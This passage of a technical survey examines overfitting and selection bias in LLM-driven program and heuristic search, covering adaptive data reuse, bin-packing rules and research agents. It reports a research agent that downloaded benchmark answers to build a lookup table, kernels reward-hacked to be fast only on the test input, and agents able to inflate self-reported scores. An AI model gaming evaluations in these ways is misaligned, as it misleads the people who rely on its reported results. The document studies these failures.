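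Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems in ALE-Bench's lite version, with 50 programs each. That comparison used the public cases, so it concerns visible scores only. Random sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for machine-learning competitions, in only two of ten such competitions, while the second method did so in six.

Each of the nine mathematical results for ShinkaEvolve comes from a single run. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show how fragile comparisons based on single runs can be. They ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on several tasks. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX had the lowest expected score from one run but the highest from the best of 40. The task's evaluator was deterministic, so the differences between repeated runs came from luck in the search.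 The best of many runs depends on how widely a method's results vary as well as on their average, as the winner's lead does in the formula for N programs.

### Choosing agent designs on 90 answers

Gideoni, Risi and Gal found a clear case of the winner's curse when the programs were agent designs, or scaffolds. A scaffold answers a question through a series of calls to a language model, for example by asking for a solution and then for a check. Here the model was GPT-4.1-nano, and the questions came from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Each search scored its scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2024, three times each, and the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

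The winning scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and random sampling with 50 scaffolds all lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the two sets. On the 2025 questions, all three did worse than a majority vote, which means asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer.

The 2025 questions were probably harder, since the majority votes, which no search had selected, also lost about 5 points. A rough calculation suggests that noise could account for much of the rest. The researchers estimated that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to 0.5 points would take more than 60 runs per question, which implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points with three runs. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then beat the average by about 5 points (2.25 standard deviations) through luck alone. The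 researchers' estimate comes from a single majority-vote design on the 2025 questions, so the figure for other scaffolds could be quite different.

Rescoring gave more direct evidence. When the researchers ran the selected scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, accuracy was lower than the search had reported. The questions were the same, so this part of the drop came from chance in the model's answers. Random sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve on the test questions also disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a run of the scaffold from random sampling.

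A typical evaluation costs $1 to $10, so running every scaffold more times would be expensive. The researchers recommend rescoring only the top 20% with more repetitions, which they estimate costs half as much as using the larger evaluation throughout. They also suggest comparing scaffolds by how often a run of one beats a run of each of the others, which gives a rare, very high result less weight than averaging does. For final results, they advise at least 300 answers, or ten runs of a 30-question contest. With rescoring and the new comparison, random sampling found a scaffold that beat all earlier winners on the 2025 questions and did about as well as a ten-answer majority vote.

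## What happens when every candidate is scored on the same data

The bound for a fixed set of programs doesn't cover ordinary program search, because each new program depends on how earlier ones scored. If an edit raises the visible score by luck, the search can keep the edit and build later programs on it. Scoring new programs on the same instances that shaped them through earlier scores is called adaptive reuse.

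*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the usual statistical guarantee fails when an analysis reuses the same data in a loop. Each step may be reliable for any input fixed beforehand, but in a loop the input to each step comes from the outputs of earlier steps. Those outputs depend on the data, so the data no longer count as a fresh sample.

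### How random guesses can reach a high score

If the right answers to 100 yes-or-no questions are decided by tossing a coin, no program can be expected to score more than 50% on new questions of this kind. An experimenter could write 400 programs that answer at random, with each program always giving the same answer to the same question. The experimenter could then score them on the 100 questions, reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50%, and let all 400 vote on each question.

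After the reversals, the average program is right on about 54 of the 100 questions. That four-question edge is luck, but a majority vote of the 400 programs combines their edges and is right on about 94 questions. On new questions, the vote is right half the time.

| Random programs | Best single program, % | Their vote, % | Limit for programs fixed in advance, % | Vote on new questions, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
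| 25 | 60 | 66 | 69 | 50 |
| 100 | 62 | 79 | 70 | 50 |
| 400 | 65 | 94 | 72 | 50 |

The limit in the table is 50% plus the margin ε from Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence. The best single program stays well below it. The vote stays below it with 25 programs but exceeds it with 100 and 400. The limit doesn't apply to the vote, because nobody could have written the vote down before seeing the scores.

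Dwork and colleagues repair the bound by counting what the scores revealed. In this example, each score supplied one bit, namely whether to reverse the program. If k bits describe everything the search has learned from the data, it can have arrived at no more than 2^k different programs, and the bound has to cover them all. So ln N becomes k × ln 2, and for m instances the margin is

ε = √[(k × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

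With 100 questions, the margin is 0.32 for 25 bits, 0.60 for 100 bits and more than 1 for 400 bits. For programs fixed in advance, the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, but under adaptive reuse it can grow much faster, with the square root of the number of programs.

Dwork and colleagues ran a larger experiment with an analyst who seems careful. She has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. She keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is large enough in both, then combines the 500 strongest attributes in a vote. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. She had already used the held-out set to choose the attributes, so it was no longer a fair test of the classifier built from them. Cross-validation would not have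 solved the problem, because it would also have used the same data to choose the attributes and to score the classifier.

Program search rarely includes an explicit vote like this. But when a search keeps each small edit that raises the visible score, it also accumulates many small advantages, some of which are due to luck.

### Limiting what each score reveals

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues propose as a remedy, lets an analyst consult a held-out set many times by restricting what the answers reveal. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each program she asks about, the algorithm does the following:

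1. It computes the program's average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It checks whether the two averages differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise.
3. If they don't, it returns the training score, which the analyst could have computed herself.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out score with noise added and takes one unit from a budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

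The analyst therefore learns from most answers only that her program has not overfitted to the training set. The noise keeps any single held-out instance from having much effect on the answers, a property known as differential privacy. This leaves her with too little information about individual instances to fit her programs to them.

The guarantee is that, however the analyst picks her programs, every answer will with high probability be within a chosen tolerance of the program's true average until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the budget for programs that overfit must grow more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats this restriction on the budget as a limitation.

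The theorem requires too many held-out instances to be useful for most program searches. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.05, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of ten, it requires about 69 million. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use. With looser settings, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the held-out set in the experiment with 10,000 random examples, although its answers could be off by up to 0.04. When 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

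Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 for machine-learning competition leaderboards. It stores the best score so far and releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter version that returns a single bit indicating whether the submission improved on the best so far.

The guarantee for this version again comes from counting. The positions of the improvements describe the whole history of replies. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so with at most T submissions, the j-th improvement can come about in at most N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1) ways. The visible score of the program at that point is then within

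ε_j = √[ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2m)]

of its true score, where δ_j is the share of the failure probability set aside for the j-th improvement. With 50 submissions, no more than seven improvements and 5,000 instances, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 150 instances, the figures are 14 and 27 points. The guarantee covers only the programs that took the lead, and the user has to set both limits before the search begins.

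In the coin-toss example, a random program would beat the best earlier one only about six times in 400 attempts. The Ladder's replies would then carry fewer than 40 bits, while the original scores would carry 400. A search that submits small edits of its best program can find many more improvements, so the limit on the number of improvements matters.

### Choosing the final program by validation score

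Agents that write machine-learning code routinely reuse data adaptively. Each program an agent writes trains a model and reports a validation score, computed on labelled examples that the model did not train on. The agent uses this score to decide what to try next. MLE-bench tests such agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. It scores each agent's final submission on a hidden test set to determine whether the submission would have earned a medal.

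*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied several search methods on 22 of these competitions. Each run lasted up to 24 hours on one graphics processor. The visible score came from five-fold cross-validation, in which a script divides the labelled data into five parts, trains the model on four and scores it on the fifth, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. The best agent won a medal in 47.7% of attempts, up from the previous record of 39.6%.

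If the agents had submitted the program with the best test score from each run, instead of the one with the best validation score, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method.

The figure measures a loss from selection, although Toledo and colleagues describe it as systematic overfitting. Such a loss can occur even when no program has memorised anything. Suppose a run produces two equally good programs, and luck in the test set gives each a 45% chance of a medal. If the two chances are independent, picking the program with the better test score wins a medal 70% of the time (1 − 0.55²), while picking by validation score wins 45% of the time. The 25-point difference comes entirely from using test scores to choose. Programs from the same run share much of their luck, so the real benefit of choosing by test score would be smaller, but rarely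 zero.

The comparison also picks only from programs that the search has already written, so it can't show whether misleading scores led the search towards worse programs.

### A fixed evaluation with hidden labels

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), a largely overlapping group at Meta, later tested where the loss comes from. They name several causes besides adaptive reuse of one validation set for both search and final selection. Agents in earlier systems computed and reported their own scores, so they could inflate those scores. The agents also split the data differently from one program to the next, so a mediocre program could survive because its split was easy. Sometimes the software that read the scores from a program's output missed or misread them.

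Ordinary bugs could do even more damage. In one competition, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. An agent's script stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers, so the function returned an error of zero for any predictions. A search that selects programs by this score will keep that program as its best indefinitely, because no other program can get a lower error.

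The group's new agent, AIRA₂, uses a procedure called hidden consistent evaluation. The researchers split the labelled data at random once, before the search. The agents train their models on 80% of it. A separate program scores every candidate on another 10% and returns only the score to the agents, not the labels. The last 10% is not used in the search, only to choose the final program.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA₂ for 72 hours on 30 competitions, three times each, with and without this procedure. They measured percentile rank, which is 100 for an entry that would have come first among the human competitors. With the procedure, the average rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. Without it, the average was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, with standard errors of about 4. The differences between these averages are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the researchers report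 gains of 13.0 and 18.4 in their discussion.

To find out how much overfitting remained, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared choosing the final program by its score on the 10% of the data that had guided the search with choosing it by its score on another 10% that the search had not used. The choice made little difference. Test performance kept rising with time even when they chose on the search data, whereas strong overfitting to those data would have made it fall. Choosing by test score would have added about 4 points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72 hours. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, caused the decline reported in earlier studies.

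There is good evidence that reusing one fixed set of data did little harm in these runs. The evidence about what did cause the harm is weaker, because the procedure removed self-reported scores, changing splits and faulty scoring code all at once. A rising test score shows only that overfitting didn't cancel out the real progress, and the visible score may still have risen faster than the test score.

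The improvement from using a fixed split makes sense because an unusually easy or hard split tends to raise or lower the programs' scores together. Changing the splits did not protect against adaptive reuse, since they all came from the same labelled data. A fixed split can therefore rank programs better than changing splits, even though the search uses it repeatedly.

Hidden labels help only if the agent can't find them elsewhere. AIRA₂ beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks in another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, but a manual audit found clean methods in only six of those 11. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers from a public code repository and built a lookup table from them.

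### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues offer a reason why ordinary research loops might overfit so little. An agent may see hundreds of scores but often uses them to make only a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. Another expert could repeat the work from a short note, which can't contain much information about the quirks of the validation data.

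The test uses three separate instances of Claude Opus, a language model. The first, the explorer, edits a training script and sees a validation score for each model it trains. The second reads the explorer's records and condenses the strategy into a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The third, the reproducer, receives only the note, the training data and some starter code, and trains a model from them. In this experiment, a strategy counts as compressible if the reproducer's model achieves at least 95% of the explorer's validation score.

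One note, for an image classifier, lists the layers and the learning rate, followed by "No augmentation, no LR schedule". The note for a language model was a dense string of abbreviations. The explorer that wrote it had made about 30 non-default choices, but reproducers matched its result with 16-token notes. At 8 tokens, performance dropped sharply because the note omitted the batch size and two architectural details.

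The bound for the reproducer's model counts all possible notes. With B tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the margin is

ε = √[((B + 1) × ln|V| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a note of 32 tokens, at 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of 0.20 with 5,000 validation examples and 0.06 with 50,000. These margins are wide because the formula treats a random string of tokens as no less likely than a sensible note. The bound is still informative at 5,000 examples, where one based on the characters of a whole training script would often exceed 1. It applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. A match between the two is evidence, though not a guarantee, that the explorer's result was sound.

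The experiment covered eight datasets, including census records, images, film reviews and text for language modelling. Most had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, the researchers had its strategy condensed into a note and reproduced from it. With 32-token notes, 38 of 41 strategies passed. The three failures were on two image datasets, where the notes left out important details. Reproducers given an empty note did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so most of the improvement came from the notes. On all eight datasets, the explorer's validation scores stayed close to its scores on hidden data.

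In a second experiment, the explorer received only the Ladder's one-bit replies. It did as well as the explorer with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The agents apparently needed to know which of two approaches was better but gained little from knowing by how much. On the five classification datasets, the gap between visible and hidden scores was at most 1.9 percentage points, inside the guaranteed margins. (For these, Bertran and colleagues used a tighter version of the formula, with margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points.)

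The researchers also tried to make the agents overfit. They gave explorers the validation examples themselves, told them to maximise the validation score above all else, and in some tasks reduced the number of examples or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points where the explorer set a new best, its validation score was more than 10% better than its hidden score. Reproducers with 128-token notes failed to match any of these 38 results. They also failed to match 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce is a warning sign of overfitting but not proof.

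In all these tasks, the explorers exploited the validation data by training directly on it. Bertran and colleagues did not test an intermediate case in which an agent sees only scores but asks for thousands of them on a small set of examples.

### How close real searches come to the worst case

Bertran and colleagues cite two 2019 studies of work by human researchers, which also suggest that adaptive reuse does less harm than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets, but models that scored higher on the old ones mostly scored higher on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

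The theory describes what a search could do with the scores it receives, and the coin-toss vote comes close to making full use of them. With 300 random programs and 5,000 questions, the vote would gain almost 8 percentage points from luck. The explorers in the main experiment had comparable numbers of attempts and validation examples on some datasets, yet their visible and hidden scores stayed close, so they were not using the scores the way the vote does. A language model's proposals draw on its prior knowledge of good training methods, so they include far fewer kinds of program than the bounds must cover. That prior knowledge can also be a weakness, because a model whose own training included the validation data could fit that data without using the scores.

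These results don't automatically apply to searches for heuristics, which often score far more programs on far fewer instances. A search that tests 10,000 programs on 150 instances gets about 67 scores per instance, while the explorers got fewer than one score per ten validation examples. The programs may also be harder to compress. A short note could convey the main idea of FunSearch's scoring function for self-driving cars, but not all of its odd constants.

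## When the hidden tests come from a different distribution

Scoring programs on more visible instances reduces the effects of luck and adaptive reuse, but it does not reduce the distribution term of the gap. So even with unlimited visible instances, a search could pick the wrong program, as in the prime-number example.

The best-studied example is online bin packing, where FunSearch evolved a priority function for choosing bins. FunSearch started from best fit, the usual rule of using the fullest bin that still has room. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH, 2024) evolves the same kind of function but has the language model describe each idea in words as well as in code.

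Both systems ran searches on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles the sizes in many real scheduling problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that on 100,000 such items, FunSearch's rule used only 0.03% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 3.79% for best fit. The search had used five instances of 5,000 items each, so the rule carried over to new and much longer instances from the same distribution.

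### Ten packing rules on twelve datasets

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested rules like this one on item sizes from many other sources. They compared five evolved rules with five hand-written ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Their main measure was excess bins, the percentage by which the number of bins a rule uses exceeds the total item size divided by bin capacity.

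Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch. FS1 and FS2 came from searches on item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, with a bin capacity of 150, and FSW from a search on Weibull items with a capacity of 100. The other two, EoH and EoC, came from the EoH team's searches on Weibull items, and EoC is the version evolved as code alone. Four of the five have published figures for new instances of the kind used in their search, and all four beat best fit there:

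| Evolved rule | Item sizes in the search | Its excess bins on new instances of that kind, % | Best fit on the same instances, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FS1 | Even spread, 20 to 100 | 2.47 to 5.30 | 4.94 to 6.06 |
| FS2 | Even spread, 20 to 100 | 3.84 to 5.20 | 4.94 to 6.06 |
| FSW | Weibull | 0.37 to 3.66 | 4.00 to 4.63 |
| EoH | Weibull | 0.56 to 2.18 | 4.00 to 4.63 |

The ranges cover test sets with different numbers of items.

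Over the 12 datasets, best fit came first on average and had the lowest excess on all but two. FS1 came second and EoC fourth. The paper gives eighth place to FS2 in its results but to EoH in its conclusion. FSW, which has the lowest figure in the table, came last. Its average excess was 113.21%, so it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound, while best fit's average excess was 5.85%.

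Best fit also serves as a control, because no search selected it for its score on Weibull items. Its excess rose by less than 2 points from the 5,000-item Weibull instances to the full suite, while FSW's rose by more than 112 points, so harder instances explain very little of FSW's rise.

The choice of test instances affects the ranking too. In a second experiment, Sim and colleagues generated, for each rule, 100 instances on which it beat all the others. They found no such instances for next fit, a simple rule that keeps only one bin open. They then checked how often each rule came within 1% of the winner on the 800 instances made for its rivals. FS2 did so on 28% of them, the most of any rule, and best fit on 12%. All of these instances had item sizes between 20 and 100, as in the search that produced FS2.

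The 12 datasets aren't neutral either. One generator produced 3,840 of the 6,064 instances, and many of the other datasets were built to test solvers that see all the items in advance. The results show that some of the evolved rules work well only on a narrow range of inputs, but a company with its own stream of parcels can't use the average to estimate its own expected loss.

Later work has often used only the narrower test. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025), which presents another method for evolving heuristics, evaluates its packing rule on five Weibull instances for each combination of capacity and number of items, and cites the results as evidence of generalisability. The results are evidence about how the rule generalises across capacities and numbers of items, but not across other shapes of distribution.

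### How a threshold encodes the training distribution

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what several of these rules do. FS1 is the easiest to follow. It looks at how much space each bin would have left after taking the item:

- If any bin would have 7 units or less left, it picks one of these, preferring the tightest fit.
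- Otherwise, it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 left.

FS1 never leaves between 8 and 21 units in a bin, because an empty bin is always available and scores higher. This suits the instances used in the search, where no item was smaller than 20, and the threshold of 21 in effect reflects that minimum. A leftover of 15 units could never be used, so it is better to keep the bin for an item that fits more tightly.

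The same threshold wastes space when items are smaller. If every item has size 10, best fit puts 15 of them in each bin of 150. FS1 opens a new bin after 12, because a thirteenth would leave 20 units free. It therefore uses 25% more bins than best fit. No visible instance contained such small items, so this waste did not lower FS1's visible score.

Even a change of units can make FS1 work less well. If all the item sizes and the capacity are multiplied by ten, the packing problem stays the same, but the numbers 7 and 21 in the code don't change. FS1 will then accept leftovers of 22 to 199, which no item can fill, and it becomes almost identical to first fit, the rule that uses the first bin with enough room. Many of the datasets in Sim and colleagues' suite have capacities in the thousands or more. FS1 may therefore have come second partly because it behaves like first fit on those datasets,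 which is a safe rule, and not because of the idea that the search discovered.

The number of items also matters. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit beats FS1 on average when there are fewer than 90 items. FS1 keeps bins open for a better match later, so with few items, many of those bins are still partly empty at the end.

FSW is much harder to read. It computes a score for each bin from powers of the item size and the remaining space, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez had to compare its decisions with those of simpler rules, item by item, to find a pattern. Roughly, FSW puts an item in a bin that it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the emptiest bin already in use if that would leave more than about 20 units of space, and opens a new bin if not. The number 20 doesn't appear in its code. Under the Weibull distribution used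 in the search, only about 8% of items are smaller than 20.

### A simpler rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez turned this shared pattern into a rule with two adjustable thresholds, *a* and *b*. An item goes into the tightest-fitting bin if at most *a* units would remain. Otherwise, it goes into a bin that would have more than *b* units left, chosen by first fit, best fit or worst fit (the emptiest bin). If there is no such bin, it goes into a new one.

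With a = 5 and b = 24, the first-fit version used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 on the distribution of item sizes used to find FS1, and 2.71% fewer than best fit. On the Weibull items, the worst-fit version with a = 1 and b = 21 beat FSW by 0.12%, EoH by 0.15% and best fit by 3.39%. These figures are for the best pair of thresholds on each distribution, so selection may account for part of the smallest leads, but the leads over best fit are too large for selection to explain.

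The simpler rule also beat the evolved ones on several other uniform and Weibull distributions, but Herrmann and Pallez had to choose new thresholds for each. Even with new thresholds, the rule needs a large number of items, few of them very small. Choosing the thresholds took minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed up to millions of calls to a language model. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that it probably helped them to know that something better than best fit existed.

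This result casts doubt on a conclusion Sim and colleagues drew from their own experiment. They retuned the constants in the evolved rules, which changed the average excess over the whole suite by 2.5% or less, and suggested that no amount of tuning could overcome such specialisation. But they tuned each rule on five instances from its original distribution, so the new constants were fitted to the same item sizes as the old ones. Tuning FS1 on instances from a new source would have been a better test.

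Best fit was also a weak baseline on the original instances, because it is designed for streams whose distribution is unknown, while the evolved rules could exploit a known one. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on packing items from these distributions. A lead over best fit on those instances therefore reflects both knowledge of the distribution and the search itself, and the two-threshold rule suggests that most of the lead comes from knowing the distribution.

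### When only the item sizes change

The datasets in Sim and colleagues' suite differ from the training instances in several ways at once. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *RAISE*. They used EoH to evolve a new packing rule on five Weibull instances with 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, then tested it with the same number of items and capacity but with item sizes from five other distributions.

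| Item sizes in the test | New EoH rule, excess bins in % | Best fit, excess bins in % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 5.182 | 1.717 |
| Normal | 6.308 | 2.803 |
| Lognormal | 1.321 | 1.914 |
| Exponential | 5.303 | 0.300 |
| Triangular | 5.765 | 3.006 |
| Average | 4.776 | 1.948 |

The evolved rule lost on four of the five distributions, though by far less than FSW did on the larger suite. It won on lognormal sizes, so a new distribution can also suit a specialised rule. The paper's headline figure, a degradation of up to 19 times, compares the EoH rule on exponential items with a rule from the researchers' own method, which had an excess of 0.273%. It does not compare the EoH rule with its own score during the search.

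The same paper found much less harm in two other tasks. In job-shop scheduling, where jobs pass through several machines, EoH evolved a rule on uniformly distributed processing times. On a test that averaged five distributions, including the original one, the evolved rule's schedules on ten machines took 1.228 times a theoretical minimum, while the best classical rule's took 1.356 times. In vehicle routing, the evolved rule beat the best classical rule with 10 and 15 vehicles and lost slightly with 5. The harm from a shift therefore depends on the task and on how the search was run.

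One possible reason is that some rules use relative measurements. The packing rule from Liu and colleagues' own method divides the space left in a bin after adding an item by the space available before, so multiplying all sizes by ten hardly affects it. They credit this choice, among others, for the rule's steady results, but they offered this explanation after the fact and did not test a version of the rule that uses absolute measurements.

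### Research agents tested on whole benchmarks

A program can also improve on tasks quite unlike those used to select it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evolved the code of a research agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to improve other code. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI. It started with a stripped-down agent called AIDE₀ and had another agent propose rewrites of it.

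To grade each rewrite, the researchers ran it on a selection benchmark with three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for contest-style problems, and improving the prompts and control code of other agents. The agent saw a public score as it worked. After each task, the system scored the agent's chosen solution on private data, and the agent's grade was the average of these scores. A rewrite replaced the current best agent only if its grade was higher. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

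Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The agents doing the tasks could not see the private data, but the outer search maximised the grade, so the grade was a visible score for that search. The winning grade may therefore be too high. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, also includes at least one change specific to the selection benchmark, a patch for a task whose scoring script failed every test case whenever one crashed.

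The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. ALE-Bench supplied contest problems, and MLE-bench supplied machine-learning competitions. FML-Bench has 18 research tasks in real machine-learning codebases. In the WeatherBench 2 task, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model and is scored on the gain in forecast skill. AIDE₄₇ is the best agent from the first half of the run, and each figure is given with its standard error.

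| Agent | ALE-Bench, contest performance | MLE-bench, percentile from 0 to 1 | WeatherBench 2, skill gain | FML-Bench, improvement in % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

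AIDE₈₅ clearly outperformed AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the production agent is convincing only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-bench and FML-Bench, their scores differ by about one standard error or less. AIDE₄₇ has a lower grade than AIDE₈₅ but scores slightly higher on two of the benchmarks, and those differences are also too small to count as a rank reversal.

The tasks differed in how far they had shifted from the selection benchmark. That benchmark already included machine learning and contest heuristics, so Srikanth and colleagues describe only the weather task as outside its distribution. The evidence from outside the distribution is therefore one task with three runs per agent. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in every run, while AIDE₀ and the production agent reached a comparable solution at most once each.

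The gains also carried over to other language models, though not clearly on every benchmark. The selection runs used Gemini 3 Flash, while the weather and FML-Bench tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In a further test with Claude Fable 5, AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on ALE-Bench, but their MLE-bench scores were within one standard error of each other.

Many of the accepted changes would help with almost any task. AIDE₀ includes the full history of its attempts in each prompt, while AIDE₈₅ includes only a short summary. By the end of a run on ALE-Bench or FML-Bench, AIDE₈₅'s prompts were about 50 times shorter, which leaves more money for other attempts when the budget is fixed. AIDE₈₅ also spreads its attempts over five general strategies, while AIDE₀ always builds on the highest-scoring program.

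Another advantage a research agent has over a packing rule is that it receives scores on each new task and can adjust its work to them. FSW gets no feedback and applies the same formula to every stream of items. The AIDE² search also used a wider range of tasks than the packing searches. Because the two cases differ in both respects, we can't tell from them which difference matters more.

### Kernels that are fast only in the test

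Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, their term for raising a measured score without a matching improvement in the intended result. They used KernelBench tasks, in which an agent writes kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) to replace standard parts of a neural network. The agents saw how much faster each kernel ran on its own, on a fixed input. The researchers then put the kernels into training runs for three kinds of network.

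A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel, when run on its own, was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original, but then either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup. Out of 38 combinations of kernel and network, there were 21 such cases (55%) for AIDE₀, 15 (39%) for AIDE₄₇ and 12 (32%) for AIDE₈₅, compared with 15 (39%) for the production agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but AIDE₈₅ had only three fewer cases than the production agent.

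The measure counts more than cheating as reward hacking. It also counts a kernel that was honestly tuned to the test input but is slower on the inputs that occur in training, as may happen for the same reason that FS1 is worse on small items. An agent that produced fewer fast kernels would also have a lower rate of reward hacking. The grade never included reward hacking, and the researchers did not establish which rewrites changed its rate. One candidate is an instruction AIDE₈₅ adds to every request for code, reminding the model that a private test will follow and asking for robust solutions.

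### When a specialised program is what the user wants

Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected "automatically tailored algorithms" to become common practice, and a tailored rule can be worth having when the stream of inputs is stable. Packing 5,000 of the Weibull items takes at least about 2,000 bins. At the rates Sim and colleagues measured, best fit would use about 83 bins more than that minimum, and FSW about 14 more. A warehouse with exactly this stream would save nearly 70 bins per batch by using FSW instead of best fit, regardless of how FSW performs on other datasets.

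FSW beats best fit by about 3.5 percentage points on a batch of this kind but does worse by an average of 107 points on the benchmark suite. If all batches are the same size, best fit is therefore better overall once more than about 3% of them resemble the suite.

Some newer systems therefore keep several specialized heuristics and record where each one applies. In *MOSAIC*, Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026) divide the possible instances into a grid by measured features and store the best heuristic found for each cell. To compare two heuristics, their system generates instances that favour one or the other, then fits a small decision tree that predicts the winner from the features. *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (2025) describes a system that creates heuristics for subclasses of a problem and has a language model choose one for each new instance. On online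 bin packing, selection by the language model was only 0.1% better than a simpler method called Closest.

Choosing a specialist is harder when inputs arrive one by one, because nobody can measure the features of a whole stream before packing its first item. The user has to rely on past data or know where the items come from.

A useful description of FS1's range would specify bins of 150 units and at least 90 items, arriving in random order, with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. It would also include a fallback, such as switching to best fit if items smaller than 20 start to appear. Readers can work out much of this from FS1's code and the task description, but FSW's range has to be found by testing it on other distributions, because its most important threshold is not written anywhere in the program.

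## What changes when the search can read the evaluator

A search that receives only scores has to learn about the visible instances by trying programs and comparing the results. Many systems also give the language model other information, such as error messages or the evaluator's source code. This information can help the model write a better program, but it can also help the model fit the program to the visible instances.

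| What the search receives | How it can help with the task | How it can help to fit the instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One overall score | Shows whether a change helped | Rewards any edit that happens to suit these instances |
| A score for each instance | Shows where the program is weak | Lets the search patch one instance at a time |
| Error messages and logs | Point to the bug | May contain inputs or expected answers |
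| The test cases | Show what real inputs look like | Let the program treat known inputs as special cases |
| The evaluator's source code | Explains exactly what counts as a good result | Reveals how the evaluator makes its instances, and any flaw in its scoring rule |

AIRA₂'s evaluation procedure, which returns scores but hides the labels, is near the top of this list. The levels overlap in practice, since a detailed error message can contain a whole test case.

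The same information can serve either purpose, as the prime-number example shows. A program that outputs "prime" for 2 and every odd number gets four of the five visible numbers right. From a score of 80%, the language model learns only that something is wrong. If it also learns that the mistake is on 9, it can make an exception for 9 or rule out all multiples of 3 above 3. Both changes raise the visible score to 100%. On the numbers from 1 to 100, the program with the exception scores 75% and the one with the general rule scores 90%.

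A search that receives only the overall score can still find the exception by trying one odd number after another, but this takes longer.

### How much feedback is useful

More detailed feedback does not always lead to a better program. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends adjusting the level of detail so that the search can act on the feedback. In one of its tasks, taken from cloud computing, the program has to finish a job before a deadline at the lowest cost, using cheap machines that the provider can take back at any time and expensive ones that it can't. The evaluator returned the average saving, separate results for each configuration, and background figures such as how often the cheap machines were available.

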